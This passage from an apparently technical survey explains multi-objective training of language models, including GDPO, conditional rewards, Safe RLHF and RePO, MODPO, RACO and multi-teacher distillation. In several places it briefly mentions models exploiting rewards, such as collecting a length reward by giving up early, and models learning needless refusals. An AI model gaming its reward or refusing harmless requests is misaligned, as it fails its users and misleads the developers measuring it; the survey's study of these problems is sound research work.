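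GDPO's lead in accuracy is less consistent across five mathematics benchmarks and three models than on AIME. It was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all fifteen. Neither method preserved the original models' AIME accuracy, which was 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% in the order of the table. The original models also exceeded the length limit far more often, in 71–92% of their answers.

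A simpler fix, which some developers had already adopted for other reasons, is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. On the smaller tool-calling model, this gave 29.3% accuracy, and none of the outputs had the correct format.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether weights could protect correctness, the harder objective. They kept its weight at 1 and lowered the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This was meant to let the model use more tokens on hard problems and solve more of them. With GRPO, the share of overlong AIME answers was 2.1% at full weight, 2.5% at 0.75, 2.3% at 0.5 and 4.9% at 0.25. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the original 55.4%. Even GDPO reached only 54.7% at the lowest length weight, although correctness then counted four times as much as length.

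### Limits found since

Later studies give GDPO mixed support. In *Two is better than one*, normalising the rewards separately kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy near its peak, while adding them before normalising led to an early peak and a slow decline. But when Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards, they found almost no difference between GRPO and GDPO at three of four model sizes. Average scores on four coding benchmarks were 26.0% for both methods at 0.5 billion parameters, 35.6% for GRPO and 35.4% for GDPO at 1.5 billion, and 43.3% and 43.4% at 3 billion. At 7 billion, GRPO scored 47.3% and GDPO 48.9%. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO as an idea that failed.

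One likely reason is that normalisation amplifies noise. Once nearly all answers satisfy an objective, the remaining differences in its reward may be accidental, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them as large as any other reward's differences. In an example from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), normalisation turns random variations of 0.05 into advantages of 1.41, compared with 1.73 for a genuine signal, and this reverses the order of two answers. GRPO has a related weakness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread of the reward sets a minimum level of noise in each update, and that this minimum doubles when the reward's variance halves. GDPO applies the same division to every reward, including those whose remaining differences are only noise.

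He and colleagues address this by weighting each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rewards on which the answers still differ then get more weight than those the model has nearly learned. On a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.3% with GRPO, 35.6% with GDPO and 36.6% with GDPO and the new weighting. These differences are too small to show which method is better. The coefficient of variation also requires a meaningful zero, which a Bradley-Terry reward lacks. He and colleagues suggest measuring such rewards from the lowest value in the batch, but then a single bad answer can change the weights.

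A small spread in safety rewards may reflect a rare failure that a developer cares about. If 15 of 16 sampled answers are safe, GDPO gives the unsafe one a safety advantage of −3.75 and each of the others 0.25. This is a strong and useful signal if the label is right, and a method that reduces the weight of nearly learned rewards would weaken it. But if the safety judge made a mistake, the signal pushes the model just as strongly in the wrong direction.

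Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, divides the unmodified total reward by a quantity based on the correlations between rewards. This changes the size of the update for a prompt but not the relative advantages of its answers, so a reward on a large scale still dominates their ranking. CorrGRPO outperformed both other methods on average at every model size, scoring 51.5% at 7 billion parameters. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and lets conflicting objectives interfere with each other's updates.

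Normalising each reward separately is a reasonable default when the rewards have different and arbitrary units. It is less suitable when the units are meaningful, or when one of the rewards is noisy and almost saturated.

### Rewards that count only past a threshold

If weights can't protect the harder objective, the developer can make the easier reward depend on it. A conditional reward replaces r_k with

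r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where r_l is the more important reward and t is a threshold. In the mathematics task, an answer would earn the length reward only if it was also correct. A short wrong answer then earns nothing, a long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2. The model can no longer collect reward by giving up early.

This table shows GDPO's AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary and the conditional length reward. The original model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

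| Weight on length | Accuracy, ordinary | Too long, ordinary | Accuracy, conditional | Too long, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the conditional reward, accuracy was higher than in the original model at every weight, and the share of overlong answers was still far lower. A three-point gap on AIME is only about one problem, since the exam has 30 a year, but average accuracy over all five mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4% at full weight. Liu and colleagues say that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the reward is conditional. This is clearer for GRPO, where the share of overlong AIME answers rose in steps from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length weight fell, than for GDPO, where nearly all of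 the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

A reward can also be conditional on something other than correctness, such as length. In Ye and colleagues' captioning work, the reward for language quality counts only if the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls between a lower and an upper limit. Both limits are necessary because a model can raise its completeness score by writing too much and its accuracy score by writing too little. Verma recommends making the combined reward conditional on correctness when a model has learned to exploit that reward.

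If the model rarely passes the threshold, a conditional reward is almost always zero and provides little training signal, so the reference model should already pass the threshold some of the time. Conditional rewards also suit automatic checks better than learned reward models, because a reward model's small error on an answer near the threshold can wrongly switch the entire second reward on or off.

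### Limits enforced by a multiplier

Sometimes the developer knows the acceptable level of an objective but not the weight that would produce it. In constrained training, the developer sets a limit and an algorithm finds the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this approach to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judged the two qualities separately, and a cost model learned to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Training then maximised

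average reward − λ · J, where J = average cost + d.

The limit is J ≤ 0, d is an adjustable margin, and λ is the multiplier, which is never negative. After each update of the language model, the algorithm checks the limit. While the average cost is too high, λ rises and harmful answers lose more reward. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness regains influence. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also take images as input, writes the rule as

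ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · J,

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate of J. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J = 2, the new multiplier is e^0.2, or 1.22. If J were −2, it would be 0.82. Because the rule works on the logarithm, λ always stays positive.

The multiplier λ is a preference weight that changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). When λ rises from 1 to 1.22, the weight on the cost rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A developer can also combine fixed and changing weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) puts preference weights on the objectives to maximise and a separate multiplier on each objective with a limit. It also describes a simpler, standard rule for updating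 λ, which adds a multiple of the violation to λ and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

### Requiring a level in every answer or only on average

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on every possible answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all the answers a model might give, so they replaced this with a limit on the average, which changes what the model learns.

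Suppose the developer wants the most helpful model whose brevity is at least 0.5. If every answer must meet this minimum, B is ruled out because its brevity is 0, and the model should always give A, which is more helpful than C. If only the average must meet it and there is no KL penalty, the best policy gives B 75% of the time and C 25%. Average brevity is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which just meets the minimum, and average helpfulness is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, compared with 0.8 for always giving A. Mixing B with A would give an average helpfulness of only 1.25. The best policy under the average constraint therefore falls below the minimum in three out of four answers and offsets them with short, unhelpful ones.

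A multiplier leads to this mixture because training then maximises helpfulness plus λ times brevity, and no weighted sum of the two ranks A first. B scores highest when λ is below 1 and C when it is above 1, so the multiplier hovers around 1 and the policy can swing between B and C. A KL penalty makes the swings gentler but doesn't solve the problem. With β = 1 and the earlier reference probabilities, λ settles at about 0.39, where the model gives A 36% of the time, B 53% and C 10%, so more than half the answers still break the limit.

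For a safety objective, B would be a harmful answer and C a needless refusal. If the limit applies only to the average, very cautious answers to harmless questions can offset dangerous answers to other questions. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another +5, so the average is −2.5 and the model passes even though half of its answers are unsafe.

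Their successor to Safe RLHF, called RePO, counts only the excess over the limit. It replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. The multiplier follows

λ_new = min(λ_old + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max),

which means that it rises as long as any sampled answer is unsafe, and never falls. Safe answers train the model on helpfulness alone, while unsafe ones also incur the penalty. In the brevity example, the excess is 0.5 for B and zero for A and C. B's score becomes 2 − 0.5λ, which drops below A's 0.8 once λ passes 2.4, and A wins. With the KL penalty at β = 1, B doesn't disappear entirely. At λ = 10 it still has a probability of about 1%.

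Peng and colleagues compared Safe RLHF and RePO on Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai and colleagues had used. The cost model gave Safe RLHF's answers an average cost of −12.50 and RePO's an average of −13.85. These averages are similar and far below the limit of zero, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers were over the limit, against 3.9% of RePO's. On a smaller Llama model, the shares were 23.3% and 8.5%. The same cost model was used in training, which tends to make both methods look better than they are. When GPT-4 judged the Alpaca-7B models' answers to a mostly different set of prompts, it rated only 51% of Safe RLHF's and 72% of RePO's as safe. These models are old and weak, but any model can have an average cost below the limit while some of its answers exceed it.

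A stronger statistical guarantee doesn't remove the problem if it concerns the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not formally guaranteeing that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. The limit is still on expected harmfulness, so a model could meet it and still answer some prompts dangerously. A developer with a safety objective should therefore check what share of answers exceed the limit, and how far the worst ones exceed it, before relying on the average. Another option is to use conditional rewards, which apply to each answer separately. If helpfulness counts only when brevity is at least 0.5, B gets no reward for being thorough, and A gets the highest helpfulness reward.

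## Fine-tuning the model for one chosen balance

The most direct way to change a model's balance of objectives is to fix the preference weights and continue training the model on the weighted sum.

### The basic procedure

The usual baseline is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). The developer chooses the weights, puts the rewards on comparable scales, and adds up the weighted rewards. The developer then trains the current model on this sum using PPO or GRPO, with a KL penalty that uses the original copy of the model as the reference. Because reward hacking makes the training reward a poor guide to when to stop, the developer regularly scores answers to held-out prompts on each objective separately. Training stops when the weighted sum of these scores no longer rises or when an old objective falls below an acceptable level.

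If earlier training already used the same rewards, training on the new weighted sum counts them twice. Suppose the current model is the best policy for weights of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on brevity, and the developer continues training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same β. The exponents in the formula for the best policy add up, so helpfulness gets a total weight of 1.3 and brevity 0.7. Training the original reference model with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and half the β would give the same policy. To get 0.8 and 0.2, the developer can start again from the original reference model, or continue from the current model and train on the difference between the two weighted sums, 0.3 times helpfulness minus 0.3 times brevity. Real training stops short of the best policy, so held-out scores are a better guide to the balance than the weights.

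### MODPO, a version without reinforcement learning

MORLHF has to sample new answers throughout training, and when it uses PPO, it also needs a critic. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided both by extending DPO to several objectives. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), needs preference pairs for one objective and reward models for the others.

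The derivation starts from the DPO identity, with the weighted sum in place of the single reward:

w₁·r₁ + … + w_K·r_K = β·log(q/p) + β·log Z.

Let S be the weighted sum of all the rewards except r_k. Moving S to the right and dividing by w_k gives

r_k = (β/w_k)·log(q/p) − S/w_k + (β/w_k)·log Z.

As in DPO, the term with Z cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for a pair in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻ on objective k is therefore

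−log σ( (β/w_k)·D − (S(y⁺) − S(y⁻))/w_k ),

where D is log(q/p) for y⁺ minus log(q/p) for y⁻. The second term inside σ is the margin, and it is the only place where the other objectives enter. If y⁺ is also better on those objectives, the margin is positive and the model has to favour y⁺ more strongly to reach the same loss. If y⁺ is worse on them, the model can favour it less. With w_k = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

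In the earlier example, answer B scores 1.2 points higher than answer A on helpfulness and 0.8 lower on brevity. Here, helpfulness has preference pairs and brevity has a reward model. With β = 1, DPO on helpfulness alone fits people's picks when D is 1.2, which multiplies B's odds against A by 3.3. With equal weights, MODPO fits them when D/0.5 + 0.8 = 1.2, so D is 0.2 and the odds rise by a factor of 1.2. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity, D is 0.8 and the factor is 2.2. The weighted sum produced the same changes in the earlier table.

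Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks, safety and answering questions about Wikipedia passages. For safety, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained six models with different weights for safety and four for each pair of objectives in question answering, and checked them every tenth of a pass through the data. On safety, with simulated labels, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse, and refusals are harmless. MODPO's lead was larger at the higher of two values of β, but its models also moved somewhat further from the reference model. On the Wikipedia questions, MODPO was ahead throughout, though the scores came from the reward models used in training.

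Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF, and training one model for the Wikipedia questions took 9.4 and 34.0. Zhou and colleagues relied on automatic judges and mostly tested two objectives at a time, so these results are a reason to try MODPO but provide little evidence about larger sets of objectives.

### Conflicting gradients

A developer with preference pairs for every objective can avoid using reward models by minimising a weighted sum of DPO losses, one for each objective. This differs from maximising a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose one summary is preferred for quality and the other for conciseness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model implies an 80% preference for the first summary, regardless of how much better its quality is. Zhou and colleagues found that this approach did worse than MODPO.

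Training on a weighted sum of losses can also run into conflicting gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step against either one then raises the other loss. A step against the weighted sum of the gradients may worsen the objective with the smaller weight even when another step would improve both.

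Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address this with RACO, which adapts an older method called conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). For two objectives, each step starts with the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁·g₁ + w₂·g₂. CAGrad looks near g₀ for the update that most helps whichever objective would gain least. The search yields two correction weights, p₁ and p₂, which sum to one. RACO clips each of them so that it can't exceed the corresponding preference weight, and then updates with

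g₀ + c·‖g₀‖·u,

where u is the direction of min(p₁, w₁)·g₁ + min(p₂, w₂)·g₂, scaled to length 1, and c is a constant below 1 that limits the size of the correction.

Chen and colleagues work through an example with a two-parameter model and two prompts, each with two possible answers. The two objectives favor different answers to both prompts. Objective 1 has a weight of 0.05 and objective 2 has a weight of 0.95. The initial gradients are g₁ = (1, −1.76) and g₂ = (−1, 0.24). They conflict, because their dot product is −1 − 0.42 = −1.42. The weighted gradient is (−0.9, 0.14).

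CAGrad's correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the objective that is meant to count for 5% gets more than two thirds of the correction. The correction points along (0.39, −1.15), which partly opposes the weighted gradient. Clipping reduces 0.69 to 0.05 and leaves 0.31 unchanged. The correction then points along (−0.26, −0.02), nearly the same direction as the weighted gradient. The table shows the losses, where lower is better.

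| Update | Loss 1, one step | Loss 2, one step | Weighted loss, one step | Loss 1, 100 steps | Loss 2, 100 steps | Weighted loss, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

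Only the unclipped correction improves both objectives on the first step. Clipping makes objective 1 worse than the plain weighted gradient does, and lowers the weighted loss fastest, partly because a correction in the same direction as g₀ makes the step longer. After 100 steps, the clipped version lies between the other two. Clipping follows the chosen weights more closely but removes much of CAGrad's protection for the less important objective, which is reasonable if the developer does intend a weight of 0.05.

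Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, any point RACO settles on has a weighted gradient of zero. This makes the point Pareto-critical, meaning that no direction offers an immediate improvement on every objective. Plain descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee, and the proof works for a correction in any direction as long as c is below 1. The proof therefore shows that the correction preserves this guarantee, but it doesn't show that the correction improves training. For two objectives, they also prove that clipping increases the guaranteed drop in weighted loss per step compared with unclipped CAGrad. Both proofs assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches. They also don't establish that the model is on the Pareto front or does well on new prompts.

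The experiments are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. On 2,000 held-out pairs, over five settings of the weights, RACO had a better front for both models than weighted DPO losses or AMoPO, which also uses no reward models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO also made Llama more concise.

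On BeaverTails, with GPT-5.1 as judge, RACO won 51–79% of comparisons for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, it won 46–49% when helpfulness had a weight of 0.2 or 0.5, and 55–64% at 0.8. The judge put harmlessness first, which favours methods that sacrifice helpfulness. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would mean a margin of error of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues tuned c for each model, between 0.4 and 0.8, and did not compare RACO with MORLHF or MODPO.

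### Keeping the old objectives while adding one

Adding an objective can worsen a model's performance on the old ones for two reasons. If the objectives conflict, some decline is unavoidable, and the weight given to each objective determines how much. Training can also erode abilities and safety behavior that don't conflict with the new objective, because nothing in the new data exercises them. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

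One remedy is to mix earlier prompts and their rewards into the new training data. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on instruction following, mathematics and software engineering. Training on all three skills together closed an average of 88% of the gap between the starting model and specialists trained on one skill each. Training on them one after another closed 78%. In the sequential run, mathematics, trained second, closed only 57% of its gap, and its accuracy fell during the software stage that followed. Instruction following, trained first, still closed 98%, so later training doesn't damage every skill equally. Mixing requires the old prompts and a way to score responses to them, which a developer working from somebody else's open model may not have.

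Training on the model's own answers needs no old data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, which trains on the model's own answers. They then tested the results on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at similar accuracy on the new task. With GRPO, the benchmark scores hardly changed, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning lost much of the earlier ability to reach similar accuracy, and in mathematics even small gains came with a substantial loss.

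The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and new models on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the toy experiment, measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%. A developer can therefore monitor the risk of forgetting using only prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over the original model's answers, but in the toy experiment the usual version, averaged over the new model's answers, explained almost as much of the variation, 93%.

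Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO samples the model's own answers and learns from bad ones. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on correct answers only, and this caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The protection therefore seems to come from sampling the model's own answers. MODPO and RACO also train on fixed pairs, so they may also cause more forgetting, though their losses, unlike SimPO's, include a reference model. It is still unclear why a larger KL divergence causes forgetting and whether the relationship holds in the largest models. A low KL divergence also doesn't remove a real conflict between objectives.

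### Distilling several specialists into one student

Ma and colleagues' own method combines specialists by having them teach a single student, and is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) had introduced it as a remedy for the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Developers first make several copies of a fine-tuned model and train each copy with reinforcement learning on one skill. Another copy, the student, then answers prompts from all the skills. The specialist for each prompt reads the student's answer and gives every token the advantage

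log(specialist's probability / student's probability).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1 instead, the advantage is −1.10 and training makes it less likely. The student learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of one reward per answer. On instruction following and software engineering, the student came close to the specialists after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per skill, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000.

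Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, found much weaker results with smaller Qwen3.5 models. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results as the average share of the gap closed, and Li and colleagues' as average scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Method | Ma and colleagues, 30B | Li and colleagues, 9B | Li and colleagues, 4B | Li and colleagues, 2B |
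|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| MOPD | 94% | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| MOPD with rescaled feedback | – | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Student of the best single specialist | – | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 82% | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |
| Adding up specialists' parameter changes | 86% | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, MOPD never beat a student taught by the best single specialist. Part of the problem was again the differing scale of the specialists' feedback. With equal weights, instruction following accounted for 94% of the combined gradient for the 4-billion-parameter student at the start of training, and the student learned little mathematics. Li and colleagues rescaled each specialist's feedback according to its spread, which helped at all three student sizes. Most of the benefit came from giving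 instruction following less weight, and fixed weights did about as well on the two larger models. *Open-MOPD* (2026) also addresses imbalance between the specialists.

Even with rescaling, MOPD scored below two methods it had beaten in Ma and colleagues' study: supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, and adding up the specialists' parameter changes. The studies used different models and data, and Li and colleagues ran MOPD for only 80 updates and with shorter answers than the supervised method had, so it is still unclear how the three methods rank. MOPD has nonetheless spread quickly, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. The 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, a student trained with MOPD, matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and scored at most 2.2 points below them on the other two.

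The specialists should come from the same starting model as the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a stronger 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its score before distillation. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%.

A second round of distillation comes closer to adding an objective later. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the distilled student, then distilled them back into it. This raised the average share of the gap closed from 94% to 99%. They did no further training on software engineering, and the score there barely changed, from 50.4% to 50.2%. This is only one run, but it suggests that developers can update some skills without training again on all the others.

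Most of this evidence concerns skills needed for different prompts, whereas helpfulness and brevity apply to the same answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including ones for safety, human preference and abstention, but each prompt goes to only one. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) instead weights several specialists at each point in an answer, according to how far each departs from a shared reference model.

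Preference weights could fill that role. If each specialist is the best policy for its own reward, with the same reference model and β, then minimising the weighted sum of the student's KL divergences from the specialists gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp((w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + w_K·r_K(x, y)) / β),

which is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. The developer could then reuse the specialists for another set of weights, but would still have to distil a new student. MORLHF, MODPO and RACO likewise need another training run for each new set of weights.

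## Training one model that takes the weights as input

Training a weight-conditioned model replaces the separate runs with one. For each training prompt, the developer draws preference weights at random, includes them in the model's input with the prompt, and scores the answer by the weighted sum for those weights. The KL penalty stays the same. The policy q(y | x, w) depends on the weights w, and the best policy for each w is the same as in a separate run with those weights. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a single model should produce one column of new probabilities given weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other column given 0.8 and 0.2. Each training step uses one set of weights, so it takes about as much compute as an ordinary step. The method relies on similar weights needing similar answers, so that training at 0.5 also helps at 0.6.

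### Writing target scores into the prompt

The simplest way to show the model the weights is to write them in front of the question:

> Helpfulness: 0.8, Brevity: 0.2
> Why do leaves turn brown in autumn?

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an early method, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. For training, it scores every answer in a dataset with all the reward models, rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adds the scores to the prompt, and then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model learns what answers with given scores look like, so bad answers are useful training examples too.

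At the time of use, a rule has to turn weights into target scores. With K objectives, Yang and colleagues ask for the highest score in the data on every objective with a weight of at least 1/K. An objective with a smaller weight w gets a target K·w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. If both rewards range from −2 to 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give this prompt:

> Helpfulness: 2.0, Brevity: −0.4
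> Why do leaves turn brown in autumn?

With equal weights, the target score is 2.0, the maximum, on both objectives. A simple linear rule would set both targets to 0, which would produce mediocre answers even when better ones are possible. However, few answers in the data, if any, score the maximum on both. Yang and colleagues therefore added an online stage, in which the model writes answers to ambitious targets and the reward models score them. They discard answers that fall below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every objective, and fine-tune on the rest together with similarly filtered original data.

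In their 2024 experiments, this gave a better front than MORLHF or averaging specialists, and used about a tenth of MORLHF's GPU time. However, Gupta and colleagues later found that the method spread its results along the front early in training and then stopped improving. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the reason, which is plausible because it trains the model to imitate the answers it is given and does not directly reward better ones.

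### Building the weights into the parameters

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), a 2024 method described by Gupta and colleagues, also uses the weights to change the model's parameters. It keeps some parameters separate for each objective, shares the rest, and combines the separate ones in proportion to the weights. It trains all of them together on randomly drawn weights, so that the parameters for one objective, such as helpfulness, work when mixed with those for another, such as brevity. Writing the weights into the prompt as well can make the model easier to steer. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLP as applying the weights in the attention layers and contrasts this with Panacea, which uses them as scaling factors inside a low-rank adapter.

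A more recent method, LambdaMix, shows the idea in its simplest form. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective its own LoRA adapter and set each adapted weight matrix to

W(w) = W₀ + (α/r)·(w₁·B₁A₁ + … + w_K·B_KA_K),

where W₀ is the fixed original matrix, r is the adapters' rank and α is a scaling constant. The same weights then combine the rewards, which LambdaMix normalises separately as GDPO does. Training starts at equal weights and gradually moves toward the extremes. Both adapters learn from both rewards, so the one labelled "helpfulness" is not a helpfulness specialist.

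If a server combines parameters to balance objectives, it has to combine them again for each new set of objective weights. Gupta and colleagues consider this computationally demanding when each query may have different weights. If the weights are in the prompt instead, all users share the same parameters.

### Online preference optimisation with weights in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues' method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), uses a prompt like the first example above. Each training step works as follows:

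1. Draw weights, rounded to one decimal place, and write them in front of the prompt.
2. Sample two answers from the current model.
3. Score both answers with reward models that see only the original question.
4. Label the answer with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and update the model with the DPO loss.

In the earlier example, the long answer B is preferred to the one-line answer C when the weights are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity, and C is preferred when the weights are reversed. The model can fit both labels only by using the numbers in the prompt.

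The labels omit the size of the difference, though. Among A, B and C, the order of preference changes only when the weight on helpfulness passes 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, so the labels at 0.7 and 0.9 are identical, although the best policies differ. Over many prompts, the order changes at many different weights, which can teach the model to change its behavior more gradually as the weight changes, but the training data don't directly specify how much more helpful it should be at 0.9 than at 0.7.

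The distribution of the weights also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 1, every balance is equally likely, while smaller values favour weights close to 0 or 1. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data, a small α produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summaries, a large α concentrated the results around one point. The best values were 1.0 for the dialogue data and 0.7 for summaries, so developers will probably need to tune α for each set of objectives.

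Gupta and colleagues tested two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than Rewards-in-Context, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, and averaging specialists trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging specialists trained with online DPO scored higher on single objectives but gave a worse trade-off between them. Because the scores came from the reward models used in training, they also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 answers. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3–15% higher than the other methods', with the smallest lead over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning. Both of these methods learn online with weights in the prompt, which may explain much of MO-ODPO's advantage over the others.

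### Multi-Objective Control

He and colleagues argue that rewarding the weighted sum isn't enough to make a model follow the weights. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), also puts the weights in the prompt, but adds a second part to the training objective:

c₁·(w₁·J₁ + … + w_K·J_K) − c₂·max(D − φ, 0).

J₁ to J_K are the usual PPO objectives, one for each reward. D is the mean squared difference between the model's average rewards and their corresponding weights, and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1. The first part raises the rewards, and the second is a penalty that applies when D exceeds φ. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative, sum to one and change during training.

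MOC chooses the coefficients using an older result about gradients. If g₁ and g₂ are the directions that improve each part fastest, their shortest weighted average, c₁·g₁ + c₂·g₂, improves both parts unless its length is zero. For example, let g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Equal coefficients give (0.5, 0.5), which improves the first part but has a dot product of zero with g₂, so it doesn't immediately improve the second. The shortest weighted average uses c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.6, which gives (0.2, 0.6). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.4, so it improves both parts.

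Doing this exactly for a language model would require a separate backward pass for each objective and calculations with vectors as long as the list of trainable parameters. He and colleagues avoid this with a cheaper surrogate. By the chain rule, each gradient depends on how that part of the objective changes with an answer's probability, and on how that probability changes with the parameters. The dependence on the parameters is expensive to compute but is the same for both parts, so MOC leaves it out. It minimises the length of

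c₁·(w₁·A₁ + … + w_K·A_K) − c₂·((R₁ − w₁)·A₁ + … + (R_K − w_K)·A_K),

where R_k is the reward on objective k and A_k the advantage, set to zero where PPO's limit on changes in probability applies. If D is within the tolerance, the penalty term is zero. PPO has already computed all these quantities, and with only two coefficients there is a formula for the answer.

The surrogate does not guarantee that both parts improve, because that guarantee applies only to the full gradients. He et al. give a proof that their expression is an upper bound on the original, but the last step drops a factor of one over the old probability. This factor is at least 1, so dropping it can make the expression too small to be an upper bound. Both parts share the same factor for any given answer, so the mistake may have little effect on the coefficients.

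### Should average rewards match the weights?

Under MOC's penalty, the weights are target values for the rewards themselves, whereas in a weighted sum they determine how much of one reward makes up for the loss of another.

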